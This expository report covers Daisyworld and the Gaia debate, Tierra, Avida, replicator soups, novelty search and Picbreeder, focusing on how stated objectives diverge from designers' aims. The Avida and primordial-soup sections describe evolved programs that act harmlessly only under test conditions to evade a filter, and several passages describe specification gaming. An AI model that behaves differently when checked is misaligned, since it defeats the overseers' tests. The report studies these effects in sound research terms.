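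Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with two kinds of daisy, described by Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%. Black daisies are therefore warmer than their surroundings and white ones cooler. Both grow at the rate

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²,

where T is the temperature of the daisies' own patch in °C. Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C. If a kind of daisy covers a fraction a of the planet and x is the fraction of bare ground, then

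rate of change of a = a × (xβ − 0.3),

where 0.3 is the death rate.

When the planet is cold, black daisies are closer to their best temperature than white ones, so they spread. They absorb more sunlight and warm the planet, which reduces their advantage. When the planet is hot, white daisies spread and cool it.

The balance is easy to calculate. Both kinds can persist only if xβ equals 0.3 for each, so they must have the same growth rate. One must therefore be as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. In Watson and Lovelock's main example, black patches are always 10°C warmer than white ones, so they settle at 27.5°C and 17.5°C. Both then have β = 0.918, and bare ground covers 0.3/0.918, or about 33%, of the planet. A change in the sun's brightness alters the proportions of black and white but not these numbers, as long as both kinds survive:

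| Brightness of the sun | Temperature without life | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 55% | 12% | 24.6°C |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 27% | 40% | 21.8°C |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 10% | 58% | 20.1°C |

Without life, the planet would warm by 30°C over this range, but with daisies it cools by about 4°C because they more than compensate for the brighter sun. No daisy responds to the planet's average temperature, and the equations contain no target for it.

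Watson and Lovelock also tried to break the regulation by having white clouds form over the black daisies, so that both kinds cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still kept the temperature steady, because growth slows on both sides of the best temperature. Daisies that cool the planet eventually make it too cold for themselves and stop spreading.

### The dispute over Gaia

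Critics soon pointed out that Daisyworld regulates itself because of its assumptions. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) gives an example in which white daisies grow best at a lower temperature than black ones. The white daisies cool the planet, benefit from the cold, spread, and cool it further. Natural selection could produce daisies like these as easily as the original kind.

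Defenders reply that no organism can grow at every temperature, so the cooling would stop before the planet became uninhabitable. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that the range of temperatures the daisies can regulate may widen if their traits mutate and selection acts on them. Boyle accepts that limits on growth matter but doubts that they are enough. If such limits always prevented life from destroying the conditions it needs, the Gaia hypothesis would have nothing left to explain.

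Daisyworld is also convenient because a daisy's colour affects its own patch most directly, so the organisms that regulate the planet are the ones that benefit, at least while the regulation is needed. This often isn't true on Earth. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) discusses a proposal that life changes how much sunlight Earth reflects by producing particles on which cloud droplets form. If producing these particles puts plankton at a disadvantage, plankton that don't produce them can spread as the defectors did in the prisoner's dilemma, because the clouds shade them too. This objection is weaker if the particles are waste that plankton would have released anyway, but then nothing ensures that their effect on the climate is good.

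The Gaia hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) cites James Kirchner's 1989 objection that Gaia is a metaphor and not a scientific theory. The strongest version, known as "optimizing Gaia", holds that life makes conditions on Earth as good as possible for itself. Toby Tyrrell's case against Gaia, which Boyle summarizes, is particularly effective against this version. A slightly warmer Earth with more carbon dioxide would probably support more plant growth, so neither temperature nor carbon dioxide seems to be at the best level for life. Earth has also frozen over almost completely at times, and major evolutionary innovations have been at least as likely to make conditions worse as better. Gaia's supporters answer that imperfect regulation is still regulation, and that it has improved over time. This reply defends only a weaker claim, that Earth tends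 to stay habitable.

Even the weaker claim needs a mechanism, and several researchers have looked for one in selection by survival. Doolittle, once a leading critic of Gaia, now argues that selection can act on things that don't reproduce, if some last longer than others. His main example is the cycling of elements such as nitrogen through microbes, water and air. Different microbes can perform the same step, so a cycle can outlast the species in it. Cycles that maintain the conditions they depend on should tend to persist.

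But without reproduction, variations can't accumulate in new copies, so this process may only sort through what already exists. What persists also needn't be good for life in general. When oxygen built up in the atmosphere, much of the planet became hostile to earlier microbes, and cycles that could tolerate oxygen displaced those that depended on low oxygen.

Timothy Lenton and others have proposed sequential selection, in which a single planet goes through many arrangements of life. An arrangement that undermines the conditions it depends on soon collapses, and another replaces it. One that happens to be stable lasts much longer, so at a random time the planet would probably have a stable arrangement. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* adds that the stable periods tend to get longer.

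Boyle's main objection is that life has to survive every collapse. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving ten would be only 35%. Earth's long record of life isn't strong evidence that the odds were better, because no one would be here to study the record if life had died out. Sequential selection could explain why a planet became stable if life survived there, but not why life survived.

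### Regulating a variable and maximizing one

Regulating a variable means keeping it within a range despite disturbances, while maximizing it means pushing it as high as conditions allow. One system can do both. In *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld*, Ackland shows that Daisyworld maximizes the area daisies cover, although it doesn't keep its average temperature at the best value for growth. Among the possible steady states with daisies, the stable one always has the least bare ground. This remained true when he added grey daisies. In a version with many more shades of daisy, he made the death rate lowest at a temperature 10°C above the best one for growth. The planet settled near the temperature with the lowest death rate, where it had the most daisies. It didn't maximize entropy production.

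The amount of life is therefore a useful as-if objective for Daisyworld, since an observer can find the stable state by maximizing it, without following the daisies' growth. But this depends on all the daisies competing for the same bare ground, so that the kind that can survive with the least bare ground displaces the others. The principle fails in Meysman and Bruers' predator model, as in the example above, where consumers alone contain 3.25 moles of living carbon per cubic metre, but consumers and predators together contain only 1.88 after the predators invade.

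Even in Daisyworld, the principle holds only for moderate disturbances. As the sun's brightness rises from about 0.74 to 1.56, the average temperature stays between 19°C and 32°C. Black daisies disappear at about 1.36, leaving the white ones to cool the planet. Just above 1.56, the white daisies can no longer cool the planet enough to survive, and when they die the temperature jumps to about 62°C. Dimming the sun slightly doesn't bring them back, because the bare planet is too hot for new daisies until the brightness falls to about 1.22. An observer who had only seen the planet compensate for a brighter sun would have little reason to expect this. Predicting it requires knowing how the daisies grow and how much sunlight they reflect.

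## Digital organisms that evolve without a fitness function

Someone who builds an evolving world inside a computer has to choose all of its rules, even if they choose no goal. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, one of the best-known such worlds. Its inhabitants are short computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray didn't write a fitness function; a type of program becomes more common if it leaves more surviving copies than other types do.

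### How Tierra works

Tierra's programs share a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. They use a language of only 32 instructions that he designed for the purpose, and each program has its own simulated processor. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
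2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs a copying routine that writes its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy its own processor. The original then returns to step 2.

The ancestor takes a little over 800 steps to make each copy of itself. The system runs each processor in turn for a short time. No program can write over another's memory, but any program can read and run another's instructions.

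Variation comes from errors that Ray built in. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3–8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup at a lower rate, and sometimes executes an instruction slightly incorrectly.

When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. Each program joins the bottom of a queue at birth, and the reaper always removes the one at the top. A program moves up the queue when one of its instructions fails, and down when it successfully executes certain difficult instructions. The reaper therefore tends to remove programs that are old or faulty.

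### Parasites and defences

Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting evolved. But it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts.

One kind of parasite can arise from a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If an error changes the third digit of the first pattern, the two patterns match, and the program calculates its length as 45 instead of 80. Its offspring have only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine. But programs in Tierra find routines by searching nearby memory for a pattern, so a 45-instruction program can find a neighbour's copying routine and run it.

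A parasite has less to copy than its host, so it multiplies faster. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find a copying routine, their errors accumulate, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey can. Other types evolved in response:

| Type | Length in instructions | How it copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
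| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Persists alongside resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and also takes over parasites' processors |
| Social program | 61 | Can copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over processors as social programs pass control to each other |

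The hyper-parasite's defence works because a parasite has to send its processor into its host's code. An ordinary host's routine returns the processor when it finishes, but the hyper-parasite's routine jumps to its own code and loads its own address and length, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The social programs evolved in the remaining population of close relatives, and cheaters then invaded that population.

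Ray argued that selection by an experimenter's criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms aren't free to find their own ways of being fit. In Tierra, each new type of program changes what helps its neighbours to reproduce, so new problems keep arising that Ray didn't have to think of. This is an advantage, but "never" is too strong. Many of the surprises that Lehman and colleagues collected came from ordinary fitness functions. For example, when Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, some evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over.

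Creativity of Ray's kind also has a drawback, which he acknowledged by quoting Peter Cariani's warning about devices that evolve their own standards of success. Cariani thought such devices wouldn't be useful for people's purposes, because their standards might well differ from ours. In this report's terms, the selection rule would drift away from the designer's aim.

### The choices behind Tierra

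Ray let the organisms compete, but he decided what they competed for. In his early experiments, he gave every program an equal slice of processor time. Copying a program takes time roughly in proportion to its length, so a program half as long as its neighbours can make about twice as many copies. Ray noted that equal slices therefore select for small programs. *Evolving Parallel Computation* (Thearling and Ray, 1997) reports that replicators that didn't need a host shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22.

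Ray could also make the slice depend on length. If a program of length ℓ gets time in proportion to ℓᵏ, and copying takes time in proportion to ℓ, it makes copies at a rate proportional to ℓᵏ⁻¹. With k = 0, the slices are equal and short programs have the advantage. With k = 1, length makes no difference, and with k above 1, long programs do better. In one run that favoured long programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

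Russell Standish tested values of k from 0.9 to 1 in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. With k = 1, which removed the penalty on length, the programs filled up with useless instructions until one took up more than half the memory. That left no room for a copy of it, and reproduction stopped. Ray had seen two communities die out because their programs had grown to 700 instructions or more while the error rate stayed the same, so probably few could still copy themselves accurately.

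Ray hadn't planned Tierra's parasites, but they also depended on his choices. They couldn't have evolved if he had stopped programs from running each other's code, or if programs had found their routines by exact address instead of by searching for a pattern. He recognised that the instruction set and operating system determine how organisms can interact.

Copying time is a fairly good as-if objective for Tierra, since an observer can name it in advance and expect it to fall. It also predicts better than program length does. Thearling and Ray added an instruction that let a program use several processors at once. In a typical run, programs first got shorter, but then a type that used four processors instead of two replaced the rest. It had 44 instructions instead of 36 but took about 30% less time to copy itself. Copying time doesn't predict which types will coexist, though, because a parasite's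 success depends on how many hosts are nearby.

### Avida and the organisms that stopped copying in the test

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a related system, Avida, in 1993. Its programs also descend from a handwritten ancestor and copy themselves. Each occupies one square of a grid, and its offspring replaces the program in a neighbouring square, so the programs that copy themselves fastest tend to spread.

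Researchers using Avida can also reward tasks, such as logical operations on numbers, by giving successful programs a faster processor. Ofria, Adami and colleagues, in *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, distinguish the system's intrinsic pressure to reproduce from these bonuses, which the researcher imposes. Avida with bonuses therefore has only a partial stated objective, because a program that solves tasks but copies itself badly still loses the competition to reproduce.

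In one study that Lehman and colleagues describe, the most complex task was to determine whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved a solution, and every solution was different, using from 17 to 43 instructions. Two of the solutions evolved through a mutation that halved the program's fitness. The experimenters had specified the task, but they couldn't predict from this which populations would solve it or how.

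Ofria's contribution to the collection describes a filter instead of a reward. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the benefit of being robust to mutations. To do this he had to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If it replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

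Replication rates stayed constant at first but then started to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They looked harmless in the test but replicated faster outside it. This didn't require any organism to have a notion of a test, because mutants that were fast everywhere were deleted and those that were fast except on the test inputs survived and multiplied.

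Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its surviving descendants could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. He succeeded when he replaced the separate test with a system that tracked replication rates along each family line and removed, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

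Ofria's filter was itself a specification, even though he had added it to a world without a fitness function. He wanted organisms not to replicate faster in the main population, but the filter only checked whether they did so in the test. Selection for rapid copying continued, and favoured organisms that passed the filter without replicating more slowly outside it. The fix that worked was to measure replication in the main population. He could do this because he knew exactly which quantity he wanted to limit and could observe it in every organism. Both would be harder for a designer who wanted to filter out "dangerous" behaviour. The account is a single anecdote without figures, so it shows that such evasion can evolve, but not how often it does.

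### Self-replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that self-replicators can also arise from random programs. The experiment starts with a soup of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, so most byte values do nothing. In each round, the system joins programs end to end in random pairs and runs each pair as a single program, which can overwrite any part of itself. It then splits the result in two and returns the halves to the soup.

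Most of these interactions have little effect. But if a program happens to copy itself over its partner, there are then two copies, and each can do the same again. This amounts to a selection rule, although the researchers specified only how programs meet and run. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether the replicators came from luck in the starting mixture or in the mutations. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, and takeovers were about as common with mutation turned off. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

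Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers revised that explanation. The original study could detect replicators only once they had taken over, whereas Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises a single replicator. This let them compare the soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
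|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them working instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps to align the copy also made common | 94,000 |

This comparison somewhat favours random generation, because it replaces whole programs at once. When Knierim and colleagues instead changed about one byte in 200 at each step, the last mixture still beat the soup, at 1.9 million programs, but the one above it didn't. They conclude that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way of finding replicators. But replicators can't spread without it, because a program can only copy itself over another that it interacts with.

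Whether replicators arise also depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. When they added a handwritten replicator, it often took over quickly, so SUBLEQ could sustain replication but was very unlikely to start it. They have no general theory of which languages will produce replicators, though the length of the shortest one seems to be a clue.

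In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup of this kind. Their 32-byte programs had to calculate polynomials, such as quadratics. A program that passed a test had a 100% chance of being chosen for an interaction, minus a deduction for the time it had used, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Passing didn't copy the program, which still had to evolve a way to copy itself.

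The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell. It recovered only when replicators that needed just a few bytes took over, leaving room for other code. The researchers wanted both copying and problem-solving, but a program could spread without solving anything.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test, as Ofria's had. One of the processor's storage locations held the input number, usually above zero, during the test and always held zero during interactions. Some programs checked this location and stopped early if it wasn't zero, which reduced the deduction for time without interrupting their copying. This became more common as the deduction increased. The behaviour was harmless here, since the programs still had to give correct answers, but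 it is evidence that Ofria's case wasn't peculiar to Avida and that selection can use an incidental difference between a test and normal running.

### Whether the innovation continued

Tierra evolved parasites and defences early on, but it didn't keep producing new complexity. Standish measured this in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, using a run of 6 billion instructions in which programs weren't penalised for length. He defined a program's complexity as its length minus the part that could vary without changing how it interacts with other programs. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything, its complexity would be 60.

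The longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity didn't rise. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion steps had a complexity of only 34. Most of the added length was junk. In later experiments with processor time, Standish found the most complex programs when k was about 0.95 or 0.96, including one with nearly twice the ancestor's complexity. But that program appeared early in its run, and only simple programs arose after about 4 billion steps.

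Standish writes that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity at first but "ultimately peter out". The usual explanation is that organisms exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) likewise reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Standish's measurements aren't conclusive because, as he points out, individual organisms on Earth also changed little in complexity for the first 2 billion years of life. He suggested measuring the whole ecosystem's complexity instead, but knew of no good way to do it.

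The newer soups also have limits. Cicala and colleagues identify the 32-byte length of their programs as one limit on what could evolve. How they arranged the tasks also mattered. A population working on a single task in isolation made little progress on the harder polynomials, even with partial credit for near misses. Populations working on 32 different tasks did much better if 5% of interactions were with programs drawn from the whole soup, because solutions to easy tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones.

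In Avida, complexity did rise over time when researchers rewarded a series of computational tasks, but that growth depended on people continuing to supply tasks to reward. Cicala and colleagues also found that a version of their soup with built-in copying solved more of the hard tasks than one where copying had to evolve. The evolved copiers found more varied routes to their solutions, but a designer who mainly wanted the polynomials solved would have done better to write the copying rule by hand.

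## Novelty search: rewarding difference in place of progress

Tierra produced a burst of variety and then slowed down. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed rewarding newness directly, instead of building an artificial world and hoping that competition would keep producing new things. They introduced the resulting algorithm, novelty search, in 2008, and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes it in full. Novelty search ignores how well a candidate does at a task and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. On some tasks, it succeeded far more often than a search that rewarded progress.

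### Scores that lead into dead ends

The case for ignoring the task starts with deceptive scores. A score is deceptive if raising it leads a search away from the intended result. Suppose a robot has to get through a maze and scores higher the closer it stops to the exit. One corridor ends at a wall 10 metres from the exit, but to get out, the robot must first go back to a point 40 metres from the exit. A robot at the end of the corridor scores well, and any small change in its route lowers its score, so a search that keeps the highest scorers will stay in the corridor. On Wright's landscape, the end of the corridor is a low peak, separated from the highest peak by a valley.

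Lehman and Stanley compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push their fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate states stepping stones, and argue that a score often fails to reward them because they don't look like progress.

Deception is different from specification gaming. The fake compiler had a high score but missed the purpose of the task, whereas the robot in the corridor has only a middling score and can't improve it. Even a perfect description of success can be deceptive, because it needn't include how to achieve it. A designer could fix the maze score by measuring distance along the corridors, but would have to know the route. Researchers sometimes train a system on a series of easier tasks instead, but someone still has to work out those tasks in advance.

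### How the algorithm works

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score:

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarizes what it did. For a robot in a maze, these are the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. It compares this descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores earlier candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared.
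3. It calculates the candidate's novelty, ρ, as the average distance to its k nearest neighbours in that combined set.
4. The most novel candidates reproduce with small random changes, and any candidate whose novelty is above a threshold joins the archive.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of candidate x, the formula is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k.

In the maze experiments, "dist" is the squared straight-line distance between two stopping places. Suppose k is 2, the archive contains robots that stopped at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and we ignore the rest of the population. A robot that stops at (0.5,0.5) is at a squared distance of 0.5 from all three, so its novelty is 0.5. A robot that stops at (4,3) is at squared distances of 25, 18 and 20. The two smallest average 19, so its novelty is 19 and it is much more likely to reproduce, whether or not it stopped nearer the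 exit.

If the robot at (4,3) joins the archive, the next one to stop there scores only (0 + 18)/2 = 9. If that one joins too, the third scores 0. So the reward for any behaviour disappears as it becomes familiar. Some learning algorithms use a similar principle to reward curiosity.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search improves on trying everything because it treats the countless neural networks that would steer a robot into the same corner as one behaviour. They also used a method called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of simple ways, and once the search has found them, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

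### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a version of the same algorithm that rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, and with another that chose parents at random. In the walking task, a simulated robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and the ordinary fitness function rewarded distance. Novelty search used the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second as the descriptor.

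| Task | Novelty search | Ordinary fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze without two of its outer walls, 100 runs | 5 solved | 2 solved | Not reported |
| Walking, 50 runs | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to find a solution, while search using the fitness function needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, which has a more misleading dead end, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. The rest of the algorithm was the same, so this is good evidence that the score was deceptive.

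The best walker from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best from fitness-based search. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs got stuck with robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because early attempts at rhythmic movement made a robot fall sooner.

These results date from the algorithm's early years and compare it with one fairly simple way of using a score. Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but a combination of novelty and fitness found more exact ones. The reason, which Lehman and Stanley had acknowledged, is that novelty search has no tendency to improve a solution once it has found one. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) identifies the same weakness in the method,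 which explores well but can't exploit the rewards it finds. Researchers have since used novelty search to find ways for robot hands to grasp objects and for four-legged robots to walk, and many later methods combine it with some measure of quality.

### Whether novelty is an objective

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as a search without an objective, yet they also write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they explain that novelty isn't an objective as their field uses the word, because an objective describes where a search should go and novelty doesn't favour any fixed region. Novelty depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and is largely unrelated to what the experimenter wants. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, similarly describe novelty search as having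 no "pre-ordained" objective function.

This is a real difference, since nobody can predict before a run which stopping place will be most novel halfway through. But for the specification problem, the novelty score is still a stated objective, because someone wrote it down, the program selects whatever scores highest, and a high score may not give the experimenter what they want.

In the maze with missing walls, a robot could wander into the empty space outside, where there was always somewhere new to stop. Lehman and Stanley had predicted that such robots would earn high novelty scores without learning anything about getting through a maze, and the search solved the maze in only 5% of its runs. Earning a high score this way is specification gaming, even though the score made no reference to the goal.

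Novelty is an unusual stated objective, however, because selecting for it doesn't make it keep rising. In an enclosed maze, the archive fills up and it becomes harder for new robots to stop far from where earlier ones did. An observer therefore needs a quantity other than novelty to predict what the search will do.

The best candidate is coverage, the share of possible behaviours that the search has reached. In *Novelty search* (2019), Stephane Doncieux and his co-authors argue that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. In the maze, this would amount to picking stopping places at random, each equally likely. That would be useful because an experimenter can only choose the numbers in a neural network, and random numbers don't produce an even spread of stopping places. Even a rough tendency towards coverage would explain why novelty search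 solves the hard maze. The goal is one of the places where a robot can stop, so a search that spreads over the whole floor will eventually reach it.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that novelty search also leads to robots with more varied offspring, although it doesn't reward them for this. They divided the area of the hard maze into 2,500 squares, generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each robot, and measured how many squares the offspring reached and how evenly they were spread. Both measures rose under novelty search and stayed high throughout 1,000 generations, even after the robots had spread as far as the maze allowed. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that because robots are never spread perfectly evenly, some areas are always less crowded, and families that can change their behaviour easily reach those areas first.

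Coverage does well on the stricter test for an as-if objective. An observer can name it in advance and use it to predict where robots will stop, without tracing how any network evolved. Coverage should also recover from a disturbance. If someone deleted every record of robots stopping in one corner, that corner would count as novel again, and the search would return to it.

It is less clear what happens when the space of behaviours has no limits. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) disputes the common claim that novelty search keeps diverging. Wiegand argues that the archive as a whole has two objectives, to leave no part of the space far from an archived point and to avoid storing points that are close together. In Wiegand's simulations, each candidate was a list of five numbers with no upper or lower bound. Within 500 generations, the archive had stopped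 covering new territory, though it was still gaining points.

The test was small, with 2 to 16 parents per generation. Wiegand also used the largest distance between any two archived points to estimate how well spaced the archive was, although the definition depends on the smallest distance. The simulations are therefore better evidence that novelty search can stall than that it usually does. Still, an experimenter can't rely on a reward for novelty to keep a search exploring new areas.

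### What the descriptor and the walls contribute

If novelty search tends to cover the space of behaviours, its results depend heavily on how its designers define that space. Lehman and Stanley write that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". In the maze experiment, they compared behaviours by where the robots stopped because the task was to reach a particular place.

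Doncieux and colleagues give an example of a worse descriptor, the direction a robot faces at the end of its run. A robot could produce every possible value by turning on the spot, so the search could cover the whole space of behaviours without exploring the maze.

Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptors in the enclosed hard maze:

| Behaviour descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| Stopping place | 39 of 40 runs solved the maze, after about 35,000 trials on average |
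| Position at up to 200 moments during the run | No significant loss of performance |
| Stopping place, to the nearest square of a 4 × 4 grid | Solved after about 117,000 trials on average |
| Distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs solved the maze |

The amount of detail used to describe behaviour mattered surprisingly little. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even with a 2 × 2 grid, which distinguishes only four behaviours. Describing behaviour by distance from the goal worked less well because two robots that stop equally far from the goal count as identical, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze. A robot at a useful stepping stone can then look the same as one in a familiar dead end.

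The walls also gave the search some of the direction that a designer would otherwise have to supply. In the enclosed maze, the search had few ways to produce novel behavior without finding a way around walls. With two outer walls missing, it rarely reached the goal, even though the descriptor and the score were the same.

The designers also built their aim into the experiment in other ways. The robots had sensors that showed the direction of the goal, and the program had to check whether each robot had reached it so that the search could stop. Someone using novelty search therefore still needs to recognise success and know roughly which features of behaviour are relevant to it. They don't need to say which values of those features are better, or which changes count as progress. This makes the specification easier to write, but it can still be wrong. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes a similar criticism,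 that what the search explores and the reward it ends up with depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

To reduce this dependence, *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) proposes having the system learn the behavior space, which people usually design by hand using prior knowledge of the task. But Doncieux and colleagues point out that the space has to suit the kind of task, whether it is learned or designed by hand. A learned descriptor that distinguishes robots only by the direction they face would be no better than the same descriptor made by hand.

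Other proposals restore more of the aim. Lehman and Stanley suggested counting only behaviours that meet some minimum requirement, much as natural selection keeps only organisms that reproduce. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and combines it with a person's choices.

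### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, already relied on human choice. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated them to produce a new set. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated the colour of every point from its position. Users could publish images for anyone else to breed further. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 images over seven years.

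Most possible images of this kind are meaningless blobs, but users found faces, cars, butterflies and a skull. The site kept every image's ancestry, so researchers could trace how users had reached these pictures. Lehman and Stanley report that the immediate ancestors of the most striking images usually looked like something else. A user might pick a picture because its shape was appealing, and a later descendant might resemble a car. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of image often failed.

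In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this by making finished Picbreeder images the targets of an automatic search. The search used the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network as the site, but selected for similarity to the target. They report that it failed to reproduce the images, and conclude that the algorithm could not have caused the failure, since it had produced those images when people did the selecting.

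This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison is uneven. Picbreeder's users could be pleased with any of a huge number of recognisable images, and the skull became a target only after they had found it. The automatic search had to match that one image exactly.

Later work also shows that not every search with a target fails. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, used gradient descent to train a network to draw the Picbreeder skull, and it produced an effectively identical picture. They first had to rearrange the network into regular layers, because gradient descent often got stuck on the sparse, irregular networks that Picbreeder had evolved. They also describe Woolley and Stanley's evolved images as identical to the originals, which suggests that at least some of those searches reached their targets,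 although the networks that produced them had many more neurons and connections.

Kumar and colleagues place more weight on the networks' internal structure. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth wider or make one eye wink while the rest stayed recognisable, whereas changing a connection in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors had become symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry, while the trained network had learned the two sides separately.

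If that difference is general, a search that aims directly for a result could produce something that works but is hard to build on. The evidence so far comes from three images, and Kumar and colleagues say they don't fully understand the cause. Picbreeder differed from the training in several ways at once, including that its networks grew gradually. The training data was a finished picture of a skull, so the experiment also doesn't show whether gradient descent could have found one that nobody had discovered.

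People also guided Picbreeder, making every selection based on their own ideas of what was attractive or interesting. Kumar and colleagues think a taste for symmetry may have helped users choose images with potential. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues recommend this kind of breeding where quality is subjective or hard to express formally. People don't have to write the aim down because they apply it at every step, but relying on them this way limits the number of candidates a search can consider.

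### Whether ambitious goals mislead

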